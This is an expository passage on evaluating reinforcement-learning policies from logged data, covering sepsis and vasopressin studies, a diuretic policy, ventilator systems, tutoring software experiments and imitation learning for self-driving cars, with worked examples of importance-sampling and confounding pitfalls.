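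The model's estimates were far too high. With their reward and average length of stay, a value of about 50 means that every patient survives. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall from 13 steps to about 7. A model that can predict survival for every patient in a group where 21% died cannot have learned what happens under unusual treatment. Their learned policies also tended to give the sickest patients minimal treatment.

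Importance sampling without normalised weights produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. The weighted versions gave plausible numbers but disagreed about which policy was best. Under weighted doubly robust estimation, the learned policy appeared better than the doctors' treatment, random dosing and no treatment, so researchers who used only that estimator might have reported a better treatment for sepsis. Under weighted per-decision importance sampling, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and never treating anyone scored highest. Doubly robust estimation uses the learned model to reduce noise, so some of the model's overestimation carries over into its results.

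Luo and colleagues repeated this kind of check on a larger scale, comparing ten policies using nine measures, three rewards and 13 groups of patients, with five random starts each, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. The table shows some of their results for one reward, which subtracts an early-warning score at every step and a further point if the patient dies. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust estimation |
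|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Behaviour cloning | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Ordinary deep Q-learning | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

The doctors' actual treatment scored −4.39. Doubly robust estimation gives every policy in the table a far better score, including one that gives every patient the maximum dose of both drugs. The behaviour cloning result is the clearest reason to doubt these estimates. Behaviour cloning tries to copy the doctors, so it should score about as well as they did, but its estimated value is −0.36.

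The values from weighted importance sampling look more reasonable, but random dosing still scores higher than the doctors and three of the four offline or ordinary Q-learning methods. Giving no drugs, alternating doses and batch-constrained Q-learning all receive the same value, −4.58. This suggests that the same few patients, or perhaps only one, carry nearly all the weight in each estimate. Ordinary deep Q-learning has the best score in both columns, but its choices agreed very poorly with the doctors' (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1).

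Luo and colleagues found some encouraging results in subgroups. Among patients whose early-warning scores improved quickly but fluctuated a lot, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, compared with −3.01 for behaviour cloning and −3.41 for the doctors. They took this as a sign that reinforcement learning may help particular kinds of patients. But this was one of 12 subgroups, and random dosing also scored better than the doctors there, at −3.14.

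### A rule for starting vasopressin

Later studies have tried to narrow the question. In septic shock, where blood pressure remains dangerously low, doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. No trial has established when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to look for the best time.

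One study used the records of 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals to learn a rule for when to start vasopressin, then used the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals to test its implications. Each hour, the rule recommends either starting the drug or waiting. The reward combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and the dose of norepinephrine. Compared with the AI Clinician, the study had shorter time steps, a simpler decision and more independent sources of data.

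The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 µg per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37) and slightly earlier (a median of 4 hours after the onset of shock, compared with 5). Under weighted importance sampling, the rule's estimated reward was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the 628 Californian patients set aside for testing, who came from the hospitals whose data were used to develop the rule, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so their data could not confirm an improvement.

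For the best-known result, Kalimouttou and colleagues used a different calculation, checking hour by hour whether the doctors had done what the rule recommended. An hour counted as a match if the doctors started vasopressin when the rule recommended starting it, or withheld it when the rule recommended withholding it. After weighting for recorded differences between patients, they found that the odds of dying in hospital were 0.81 times as high when care matched the rule as when it did not (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving.

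This odds ratio compares patients whose doctors chose how to treat them, without being assigned to follow or ignore the rule. A team that starts vasopressin promptly may also be quicker to give the right antibiotic or drain an abscess, and either could save the patient. The study had no data on the source of infection or when doctors controlled it. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians that uses OVISS as its example, also lists antibiotics and the use of other vasopressors as missing factors.

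The study's E-value, the measure of robustness discussed with the Korean stroke registry, was 1.46. This means an unrecorded factor could account for the whole association if it were linked to both matching care and survival by a risk ratio of 1.46 each. By the same formula, risk ratios of about 1.27 could make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have an effect of that size.

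Kalimouttou and colleagues checked for hidden bias in two further ways. They first tested whether matching care was associated with dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, which no treatment should affect, and found no clear association. This test can detect some errors in the analysis, but not bias from prompt antibiotics, which affect whether patients die but not whether they die in an odd-numbered hour. They also tested a rule of starting vasopressin in every patient two hours after the onset of shock, which they chose because it should show no benefit. They again found no clear association with mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). This result also suggests that any benefit from starting early would depend on choosing the right patients.

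The main result depended on the study's settings. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The results were also not significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for all parts of the reward. Each change produces a somewhat different rule, so these findings don't refute the main result. But if adding vasopressin earlier saves lives, similar rules should show a similar benefit.

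The exact hour when the rule starts vasopressin also has little direct support. Doctors gave vasopressin to 2,362 of the patients for whom the rule recommended it, but only 338 of these patients (14%) first received it in the recommended hour.

Murray and colleagues object to the reward and to the simple rules used for comparison. The reward subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 point whenever the dose of norepinephrine fell. Ignoring discounting, twenty hourly reductions would cancel out a death. The researchers also compared the learned rule with simple ones, such as adding vasopressin when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg per kilogram per minute, and the simple rules did worse than the doctors. According to guidelines, some doctors add vasopressin at 0.25 to 0.5, so the simple rules added it too late to be a good comparison. Murray and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.25, or starting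 six hours after the onset of shock. If a rule like that did as well as the learned rule, hospitals would have little reason to use the more complex one.

Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs are another reason for caution. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04), which is compatible with a small benefit or none. Those trials did not test the OVISS rule, and better timing might reduce deaths more than the drug did on average. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah warned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

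### A diuretic policy that usually leaves the choice to doctors

A policy is easier to evaluate if it departs from usual medical practice only where a change seems worthwhile. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* applies this idea to loop diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid. Doctors give them to patients who are short of breath because fluid has built up in their lungs. The study's method, PROP-RL, decides once a day whether to give the drug.

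The researchers used 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, learning the policy from those in 2015 to 2018 and testing it on the 6,805 from 2019. Of the policy's 60 states, 36 were "unimportant", meaning neither choice seemed to affect survival much, and there the policy leaves the decision to the doctor. In another 22 states, it recommends what most doctors already did. In the remaining two, it always recommends a diuretic, which doctors had given only about a third of the time.

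This restraint left far more usable data than the sepsis policies had, with an effective sample size of 3,168, nearly half of the test stays. When the researchers removed the rule about unimportant states, no learned policy reached an effective sample size of 10%, and they could not evaluate any of them reliably.

Mortality under the policy was estimated at 5.7% using weighted importance sampling, compared with 6.2% under the doctors. The estimated reduction was 0.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 1.05). This two-sided interval just includes zero, while the reported p-value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two unusual states, estimated mortality was 2.2% under the policy, compared with 3.8% under the doctors, and the interval for the difference excluded zero.

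Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from these 2,152 stays. A reduction of 0.52 percentage points across 6,805 stays is about 35 fewer deaths, and a reduction of 1.58 points across the 2,152 is about 34 fewer. The study's result therefore depends mainly on whether doctors were wrong to withhold diuretics from patients in two states.

Patients in these states were older than average and had mild kidney impairment, which may be why doctors hesitated. The researchers argue that the patients might still benefit, because they had high levels of BNP, a substance in the blood that rises when excess fluid strains the heart. This argument fits one state, where BNP averaged 540 compared with 397 among all patients, but fits the other less well, where it averaged 406. Doctors may also have seen signs of dehydration that were not recorded. If so, the patients who received diuretics would differ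 from those who did not.

PROP-RL gives doctors a specific question to examine, whereas a policy that changes doses in hundreds of states offers no obvious starting point. Doctors could review the records of patients in the two states, and if experts were undecided, a trial could randomly assign diuretics to similar patients.

The study also shows how much the result depends on choices made during development. When the researchers repeated the work with a single data split and a single definition of the states, the policy's estimated mortality in the worst case was 7.5%, higher than the doctors' 6.2%. The full method chose its settings by comparing results over ten splits.

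### Ventilator settings and patients who are easier to treat

Doctors adjust ventilators many times during a stay, so ventilation also suits reinforcement learning. An early system, VentAI, recommended the size of each breath, the oxygen concentration and the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm* reports an estimated return of 83.3 for its policy, compared with 51.1 for doctors, and 84.1 for the policy in a second database. Like the value of the AI Clinician's policy, these returns are estimated from records, and doctors did not use VentAI's recommendations to treat any patients.

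Researchers from Seoul National University Hospital, Mayo Clinic and other centres published a newer system, VentPilot, on 1 October 2026. Azra Bihorac, whose own group works on such methods, describes the study in a Nonalgorithmic commentary, *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026). VentPilot learned from the records of 3,002 adults and took the preferences of intensive care doctors into account. The researchers tested it on the records of 283 patients in Seoul and 1,011 at Mayo Clinic.

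The main outcome in the VentPilot study was ventilator-free days, the days within a fixed period that a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. After weighting for recorded differences, patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations had 5.0 more such days in Seoul and 3.1 more at Mayo Clinic. Fitted Q-evaluation also gave VentPilot a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions. That estimate is in units of the study's reward, so it doesn't show that following VentPilot would produce the extra days.

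A difference of this size can arise even if the recommendations have no effect. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, half have lungs that recover easily and average 20 ventilator-free days. The other half have difficult complications and average 10. Doctors use standard settings, which match the policy, for 80% of the easy patients and 40% of the difficult ones. The 600 patients whose settings match the policy then average 16.7 ventilator-free days, and the other 400 average 12.5. The difference is 4.2 days, although changing the settings would not have helped anyone.

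Weighting removes this difference only as far as the records show which patients were difficult. The same argument applies to OVISS and to the AI Clinician's mortality graphs. The association also appeared at Mayo Clinic, outside the hospital where the researchers first tested the system, but both hospitals' records could contain the same bias.

### Tests with patients

A randomised trial removes this problem because chance, not the patient's condition, determines the treatment. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes the design of VASSPR, a trial that addresses the central question in OVISS but doesn't test the learned rule. The trial assigns whole hospitals to one of two strategies and later switches them to the other. Under one strategy, doctors add vasopressin when the combined dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg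 of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the other, they wait until it reaches 0.4.

The median dose at which the OVISS rule would start vasopressin, 0.20, lies between these thresholds, and the higher threshold is close to the doctors' median of 0.37. If patients do better under the lower threshold, that result will support starting earlier much more strongly than the records can. The trial could not show that the learned rule is better than a fixed threshold, since no hospital follows the rule. If the two strategies lead to similar results, selecting patients carefully might still help, but the case for starting vasopressin in 87% of patients would be weaker.

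Doctors in VASSPR can overrule the assigned strategy if they think a patient needs different care, either by starting vasopressin at another dose or by not using it at all. This protects patients and resembles how a hospital would introduce a guideline. It also makes the two groups more alike, so the trial may underestimate how much the strategies would differ if doctors followed them strictly.

Researchers have gone further with insulin, where the outcome appears within hours and doctors can correct a poor dose. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a system called RL-DITR on 16 patients with type 2 diabetes. The system chooses the next dose using a model of how patients respond to insulin. During the trial, the patients' average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre, which met the target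 the researchers had set in advance.

This result shows that a hospital can use such a system for a small number of patients, and the outcome was measured in people who had received its doses. But there was no control group, and the 16 patients' glucose was compared only with their own levels at the start. Patients who enter hospital with high glucose usually improve under ordinary care too, with regular meals and closer attention to their insulin, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to RL-DITR. Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out rare but serious episodes of low blood sugar.

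Dosing decisions are much harder to test in sepsis than in insulin treatment. Glucose responds quickly and doctors can measure it several times a day, so they can see whether a dose was roughly right. A patient with sepsis may die weeks after a decision about fluids, and most patients survive or die for reasons that have little to do with any single dose, so a trial would need many more patients to detect a difference in deaths. The OVISS team plans to use its model in real clinical settings before offering it more widely, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*.

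### What clinicians do with a recommendation

The estimates from records assume that doctors follow a policy at every step. In practice, a doctor sees a recommendation and decides what to do. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) studied this decision in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*. They built a display that recommended sepsis treatments and explained them, and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to use it while deciding on cases from real patients.

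Some clinicians ignored the recommendations, some trusted them, and many followed one part of a recommendation while rejecting or postponing another, which the researchers call negotiation. A clinician might accept the advice to start a vasopressor but give more fluid first. Explanations generally increased clinicians' confidence in the system, but did not determine whether they would follow a particular recommendation. Because the cases came from records, the study could not show whether negotiation led to better outcomes than ignoring or trusting the system.

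Off-policy evaluation is harder when clinicians negotiate, following only part of a recommendation. Suppose the records support a policy of giving little fluid together with an early vasopressor. If clinicians adopt the vasopressor but keep giving the usual amount of fluid, patients receive neither the old treatment nor the one the researchers evaluated. This mixed treatment may be better than both, because the clinician knows something missing from the record, or worse than both, because the two parts of the recommendation only work together.

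Researchers can plan for this by giving clinicians a choice. Gottesman and colleagues suggest showing several reasonable treatments, with the system's confidence in each, and letting the doctor choose. Such a policy is also easier to evaluate than one that always picks a single action. PROP-RL instead makes no recommendation when the choice seems unimportant. Its researchers hope this will reduce alert fatigue, the tendency of doctors to ignore all warnings from a system that interrupts them too often.

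## What changes in education, where some teaching decisions can be randomised?

Tutoring software constantly chooses between options that teachers would all accept. It can show a pupil a worked example or set a problem, give a hint or wait, start a new topic or return to an old one. Where nobody knows which option is better, the software can choose at random and store the probability of each choice. Researchers then don't have to estimate the behaviour policy, and the choice can't depend on anything missing from the record. This avoids two of the main weaknesses of the sepsis studies.

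### Deciding what to teach when knowledge is hidden

The best next exercise depends on what the pupil already knows, which nobody can observe directly. Pupils sometimes guess correctly, and sometimes make a slip on something they understand. Many tutors handle this with *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, a model in which a pupil has either learned a skill or not. Let $p$ be the estimated probability that the pupil has learned it, $g$ the chance of a correct guess and $s$ the chance of a slip. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule changes the estimate to

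$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)\,g}$$

The pupil may also learn from the exercise, with probability $\ell$, which raises the estimate to $p' + (1-p')\,\ell$. With $p = 0.4$, $g = 0.2$, $s = 0.1$ and $\ell = 0.15$, one correct answer raises the estimate to 0.79 and a second raises it to 0.95, a common threshold for moving on. If the first answer is wrong instead, the estimate falls to 0.22.

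Knowledge tracing in this form does not account for forgetting, so a pupil who passes the threshold today may fail a test next month. In 1972 the psychologist Richard Atkinson modelled each German word a student was learning as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. His policy always chose the word most likely to become permanently learned. On a delayed test, students taught this way did 108% better than students who saw words in random order, while students who chose their own words did 53% better than the random-order group.

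Work on teaching also shaped the theory of decision-making. Richard Smallwood tested a learned teaching policy on students for his 1962 dissertation, and his results prompted Edward Sondik's 1971 dissertation on planning when the true state is hidden.

### The price of random choices

Random choices make a log more informative, but they give some pupils worse teaching. A tutor could limit the harm by giving its preferred exercise 80% of the time and each of two alternatives 10% of the time. A researcher evaluating a policy that always picks one of the alternatives would then need a weight of 10 per decision, or a million after six decisions. If the tutor chose evenly among the three exercises, the weight after six decisions would be only 729.

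A course may also have few students. If 60 students are split evenly between two policies, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, and a worthwhile improvement in teaching may well be smaller. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations with the same probability takes about 400 students per group. To try again, researchers must wait for the next course. *Get a Head Start*, by Gao, Yang and Chi, describes how researchers must learn a tutoring policy entirely offline and then give it directly to the next semester's students.

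### Asking or telling in a physics tutor

Cordillera teaches introductory college physics through conversation. At each step of a problem, it can tell the student the next step or ask for it, and can also ask the student to justify it. The physics stays the same whichever option it picks. Chi (2009) applied reinforcement learning to small decisions of this kind in *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter*.

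The researchers had Cordillera make these decisions at random with real students. They used the log to estimate how students moved between states, then calculated a policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Chi, VanLehn and colleagues (2010) considered 50 features for describing the state. The most influential features concerned the physics content and the system's performance. The selection procedure rarely chose features of the student's performance or background, so the policy adapted more to the material than to the student.

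Chi and colleagues concluded that a fairly small log was enough to learn an effective policy. But they compared the new students with students from earlier data sets, so differences between the groups could explain part of the result.

*An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language tutoring system* more directly compares two sets of policies learned from existing data. The researchers designed one set, NormGain, to favour decisions that helped learning, and the other, InvNormGain, to favour decisions that helped little or not at all. Students taught with the NormGain policies learned more. This is good evidence that such small decisions matter, but no school would choose the InvNormGain policies, so the difference doesn't show how much NormGain would improve on ordinary teaching.

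The name NormGain refers to the normalised learning gain, the share of the possible improvement that a student achieves:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{100 - \text{score before}}$$

A student who rises from 40 to 70 and one who rises from 90 to 95 both have a gain of 0.5. If the second student falls to 85 instead, the gain is −0.5. A few lucky or careless answers by strong students can therefore change this reward as much as substantial learning by weaker ones.

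### From a random log to 2,000 players of a fractions game

Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, developed a policy from logged data and deployed it in Refraction, a game in which players split laser beams to send the right fraction of power to each spaceship. Many online players left early, so the researchers wanted to order the game's seven concepts to keep people playing. Each concept was a set of two to four levels. The policy made up to six choices per player and could leave one concept out.

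For about six weeks, the game chose uniformly at random among the concepts allowed at each point, and 11,300 players reached the first choice. The rules allowed 560 fixed orders of concepts. Even if nobody had quit, only about 20 players on average would have followed each order to the end.

The reward was one point for each completed concept after the first. Mandel and colleagues tried two dozen ways of learning a policy and estimated the value of the resulting policies with per-decision importance sampling. They divided the log into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on players from a period excluded from its training data, because the mix of players changed during school holidays.

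The best method compressed 4,500 measurements of play into two numbers and used them to track ten hidden player states. Models with 15 or 20 states predicted the behaviour of new players better but produced worse policies. A more detailed model can become more accurate about aspects of play that are irrelevant to which concept should come next.

Mandel and colleagues then ran four policies at the same time, with 500 players each. Players under the adaptive policy earned 0.38 more points than players who got random orders, an improvement of 32%, or roughly one extra level. The adaptive policy also clearly beat the order the game's designers had chosen and tested, which did no better than random.

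The fourth policy, a fixed order derived from the adaptive one, did not differ significantly from random order (p = 0.11). Mandel and colleagues don't report a test of the adaptive policy against this fixed order, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from adapting to individual players.

All four average rewards fell within the 95% intervals calculated from the log. This supports using importance sampling for a short sequence of random choices, although the intervals were wide. Policies trained to directly maximise the importance-sampling estimate did poorly on held-out periods, which is another case where the highest estimate was partly due to luck.

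### Why importance sampling can favour short lessons

Refraction involved at most six choices, but a tutoring session can involve dozens, and different policies can lead to sessions of different lengths. Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, show that importance sampling can then favour the policy with shorter trajectories, even if that policy is worse.

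Suppose a tutor flips a coin before each step to decide whether to set another exercise or end the lesson with a test. Every pupil would score 50 under a policy that gives the test immediately, and 80 under one that sets nine exercises first. On average, half the lessons in the log will match the short policy, but only 1 in 1,024 will match the long one.

In a log of 100 pupils, the short policy's estimated value is about 50. There is a 91% chance that no pupil matches the long policy, which makes its estimated value 0. If one pupil does match, that pupil's weight of 1,024 makes the estimate 819. The average over many logs is the correct value, 80, so the estimator is unbiased. But a researcher who picks the policy with the higher estimate picks the worse one 91% of the time, and needs at least 710 pupils to be more likely to pick the better one.

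The direction of the error depends on how the researcher defines the reward. If the reward is the number of points lost, −50 for the short policy and −20 for the long one, an estimate of 0 for the long policy makes it look better. The researcher then picks the right policy, but still without any evidence about it. Weighted importance sampling gives no estimate when no student in the log matches the policy, which at least makes the gap in the log obvious.

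Doroudi and colleagues call selection unfair when it picks the worse of two policies more often than not. They give conditions that rule this out and propose an estimator that reduces the unfairness caused by recorded sequences of unequal length. In classrooms, these lengths can differ considerably. In an experiment with a fractions tutor, pupils under one policy completed about 48 problems on average, while those under the other policies completed 28 or fewer.

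### Testing a policy on several kinds of simulated pupil

Model-based evaluation avoids long products of weights, but a policy learned from a model of pupils can exploit that model's errors. *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill, 2017) proposes simulating each policy on several plausible models, including models it was not learned from. The table shows invented predictions of test scores out of 16.

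| | Pupils either know a skill or don't | Skills improve gradually | Pupils forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy learned from the "know or don't" model | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Simple rule | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Current teaching order | 9 | 8.5 | 8 |

A researcher using only the "know or don't" model would expect the learned policy to gain two points over the current order. The other two models predict it would do worse. The simple rule beats the current order under all three models, so it is the safer candidate for a classroom experiment.

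The method came out of a disappointing experiment with the fractions tutor, which had 155 activities for fourth and fifth graders, aged about nine to eleven. The researchers collected data from more than 1,000 pupils. To protect their learning, the tutor began with 26 activities that covered essential material and respected its prerequisites, before choosing at random from the rest. An experiment with more than 300 pupils then compared five policies and found no significant difference in the pupils' test scores. The earlier simulations had overestimated how well the adaptive policy would perform, and had assumed that every pupil would complete 40 problems.

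For the next experiment, the researchers used the matrix to choose a policy that set the quickest problems first and skipped those whose skills the pupil had probably mastered. The comparison policy set standard practice problems and cycled through the topics. The models predicted that the new policy would add between 0.31 and 2.23 points to a test score out of 16, and most predicted a gain of at least one point.

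The gain did not appear. Among 220 pupils, the average score was 7.97 under the new policy and 8.12 under the comparison. Pupils under the new policy improved slightly more since the first test (1.55 points against 1.32), but the difference was not significant.

One likely reason was a gap in coverage in the earlier data, where pupils had usually met the "quick" problems after doing many others and had become faster by then. When the new policy set those problems at the start, pupils took much longer. Every model in the matrix used timings from the earlier data, so the models could agree and still share this error. The pupils taught under the new policy also came from a different population, and a later analysis predicted a much smaller benefit for one school district.

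More detailed simulated pupils may help. In *Evaluating Alternative Training Interventions Using Personalized Computational Models of Learning*, MacLellan, Stowers and Brady (2024) automatically tuned models to individual learners in a fractions tutor and found that this improved predictions of the learners' behaviour. They want designers to use such models to compare interventions before running costly experiments. In Refraction, however, the models that predicted players best did not produce the best policies.

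### How often learned policies helped, and whom

By the end of 2018, researchers had run about 40 experiments comparing a learned teaching policy with other ways of ordering activities. In just over half, the learned policy significantly outperformed every alternative. It did so in 11 of 14 experiments on material such as vocabulary, where items are largely independent and psychologists have good models of forgetting. No experiment on ordering interrelated topics, such as the parts of a mathematics course, found a learned policy that beat all the alternatives. Only 3 of the 15 classroom experiments found a significant overall benefit.

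Weak comparisons make this record look better than it is. Of the 24 experiments that found a benefit, overall or for weaker students, 17 compared the policy only with random ordering or with other learned policies not known to work well. A teacher's usual order or an established rule for spacing revision would have been a harder test. Random order is not always a poor choice, though, as the designers of Refraction found.

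In four of ten experiments with policies that chose the type of activity, such as a worked example or a problem, only lower-performing students benefited significantly. This is plausible because beginners tend to learn more from worked examples and advanced students more from solving problems. But when there is no overall effect, researchers may find a benefit in some subgroup by chance, so they need to confirm it with a new group of students.

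An average can also hide harm to weaker pupils. Suppose policy A adds 10 points for stronger pupils and 2 for weaker ones, while policy B adds 6 and 8. In a class with 70 stronger and 30 weaker pupils, A averages 7.6 and B averages 6.6. If everyone gets A, each weaker pupil gains 6 points fewer than under B. Giving each group its better policy raises the average to 9.4.

Gao and colleagues start from the same observation, that subgroups of students can do best under different policies, and study how to select a policy for each student on demand. This is difficult because the tutor must place new students in a subgroup before it has much data on them. Each subgroup's estimates also rest on fewer logged students, so a policy is more likely to look best by chance.

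A policy can also allocate human attention. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Gao and colleagues test a policy that changes the human tutor's role according to the student's needs. They build on preliminary evidence that lower-performing students gain more when human tutors work alongside software. If tutors have limited time, the designers of such a policy also have to consider what other students lose.

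### Rewards that stand in for learning

Players could leave Refraction at any time, so Mandel and colleagues couldn't give them a final test and rewarded completed concepts instead. Completing a concept takes some skill, but players could get through most levels by trial and error. The adaptive policy also seems to have started players who struggled in the introduction on a spatial puzzle concept with no mathematics, while the others started with halves. The first concept earned no points, so a struggling player who completed two concepts got the same reward as a stronger player who did, despite practising one fraction concept instead of two. Starting with the spatial concept may still have been the best way to keep struggling players from quitting, but only a test of fractions could show whether they learned more.

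Rewarding speed has a similar weakness. A tutoring system from 2000 learned to reduce the time students spent on each problem, but a policy can do that by choosing quick problems that teach little.

In a simulation presented in 2026, an agent earned one point for each correct quiz answer, lost one for each step and gained 500 when the simulated student mastered the material. It cut the average number of steps from about 37 to 25, and chose quizzes slightly more often than teaching or revision (36–39% of choices, compared with 33% in an even split). But the simulated student never forgot anything, so there was little reason to choose revision.

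Measuring several outcomes reveals such trade-offs. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* compared an adaptive online course with two other ways of assigning activities. It measured learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout, and its model did well on the three combined. Dropout can also distort the measured learning gains, as unreturned questionnaires distorted measurements of patients' quality of life.

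Tutors based on language models make the action harder to define. In a student project at Stanford, Bora used a deployed tutor's conversations to learn a policy that chooses one of eight teaching moves at each turn. A language model then puts the move into words. With only eight actions, the log can contain many examples of each, but two hints may differ greatly in how much of the answer they give away. The same move may also have a different effect if developers replace the language model, which makes the old log less informative. Bora's project came to focus on how far off-policy evaluation can be trusted once the learned policy departs from the logged conversations. A tutor that chose some of its moves at random and stored the probabilities would provide better data to answer that question.

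## Why is recorded human driving not enough to train and test a self-driving car?

Tutoring software can choose some of its hints at random, but a self-driving car can't swerve at random in traffic to see what happens. Developers therefore often start from recordings of people driving, which they can collect in huge amounts. A car can learn ordinary driving well from these recordings, but they contain little about danger and almost nothing about recovering from a serious mistake. They also don't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had done something else, which makes testing as difficult as training.

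### What driving logs contain

A driving log records a car's position, speed and heading several times a second, together with the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. Many logs also include camera images. The public data set nuPlan contains 1,300 hours of driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) used a different log of more than 100,000 miles, which a fleet of vehicles recorded in San Francisco.

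Most recorded human driving is uneventful. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a model for the robotaxi company Waymo on about 60 days of continuous driving that included no real collisions. Good drivers also correct small drifts early, so a log has many examples of a car slightly off the centre of its lane and hardly any of a car with two wheels on the pavement.

Researchers have begun to collect rare situations deliberately. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, released 4,021 segments of Waymo driving, about 12 hours, showing situations with a frequency below 0.03%. If that figure is a share of driving time, they would have needed at least 40,000 hours of driving to find them. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents a smaller set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios, gathered over two years, with road closures,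 accidents, bad weather and overtaking. These collections fill some gaps, but they mostly show competent drivers handling unusual scenes, and contain few examples of recovery from trouble that a learned policy has caused.

### How small errors grow

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes the logged actions most probable:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

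Behavior cloning, which trains a model to imitate recorded human driving, assumes that new examples will resemble the training data, as other supervised learning does. A car driven by such a model breaks this assumption because its steering affects the situations it encounters next.

Suppose a drive has $T$ steps, and in any state a human driver would reach, the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$. Each step of bad driving costs 1. In the worst case, the first mistake takes the car into states that the log doesn't contain, and it drives badly from then on. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, so the expected extra cost is at most

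$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second, makes a mistake in one of every 10,000 on average, and drives badly for the rest of the trip after a mistake. A one-minute drive has 600 steps, of which an expected 18 are bad. A two-minute drive has about 70 bad steps, almost four times as many. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the expected numbers would be only 0.06 and 0.12. About 94% of one-minute drives contain no mistake, and the others contain about 30 seconds of bad driving on average.

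Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the bound $T^2\epsilon$, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier, and note that in some problems the loss does grow with the square of $T$. On the road, drivers can usually recover from a mistake sooner than this worst case assumes. If a competent driver could correct any single mistake within $u$ steps, the bound becomes $uT\epsilon$, which is 1.2 steps for the one-minute drive with a two-second recovery. But $\epsilon$ in this bound is the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, and a low error rate on the log doesn't guarantee a low one there.

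Recording more of the same driving may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to steer in a racing game where the kart can fall off the track. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

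1. Train a policy on the expert's driving.
2. Let that policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.

The data soon include the policy's own typical mistakes and the right response to them. After enough rounds, a number roughly proportional to $T$, the expected number of disagreements with the expert grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$ for at least one of the policies. In the racing game, DAgger used one lap per round, and the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

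A half-trained policy can safely make mistakes in a kart-racing game, because a kart that falls off the track reappears in the middle. On a public road, the policy would have to drift towards the kerb or another vehicle so that an expert could label the right response. A safety driver would take over well before the worst states, so the data would lack the examples that are most needed. An expert can instead label recordings afterwards, but has to judge the right steering from a screen, without feeling how the car responds. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) also points out that it may not be possible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner would meet during training.

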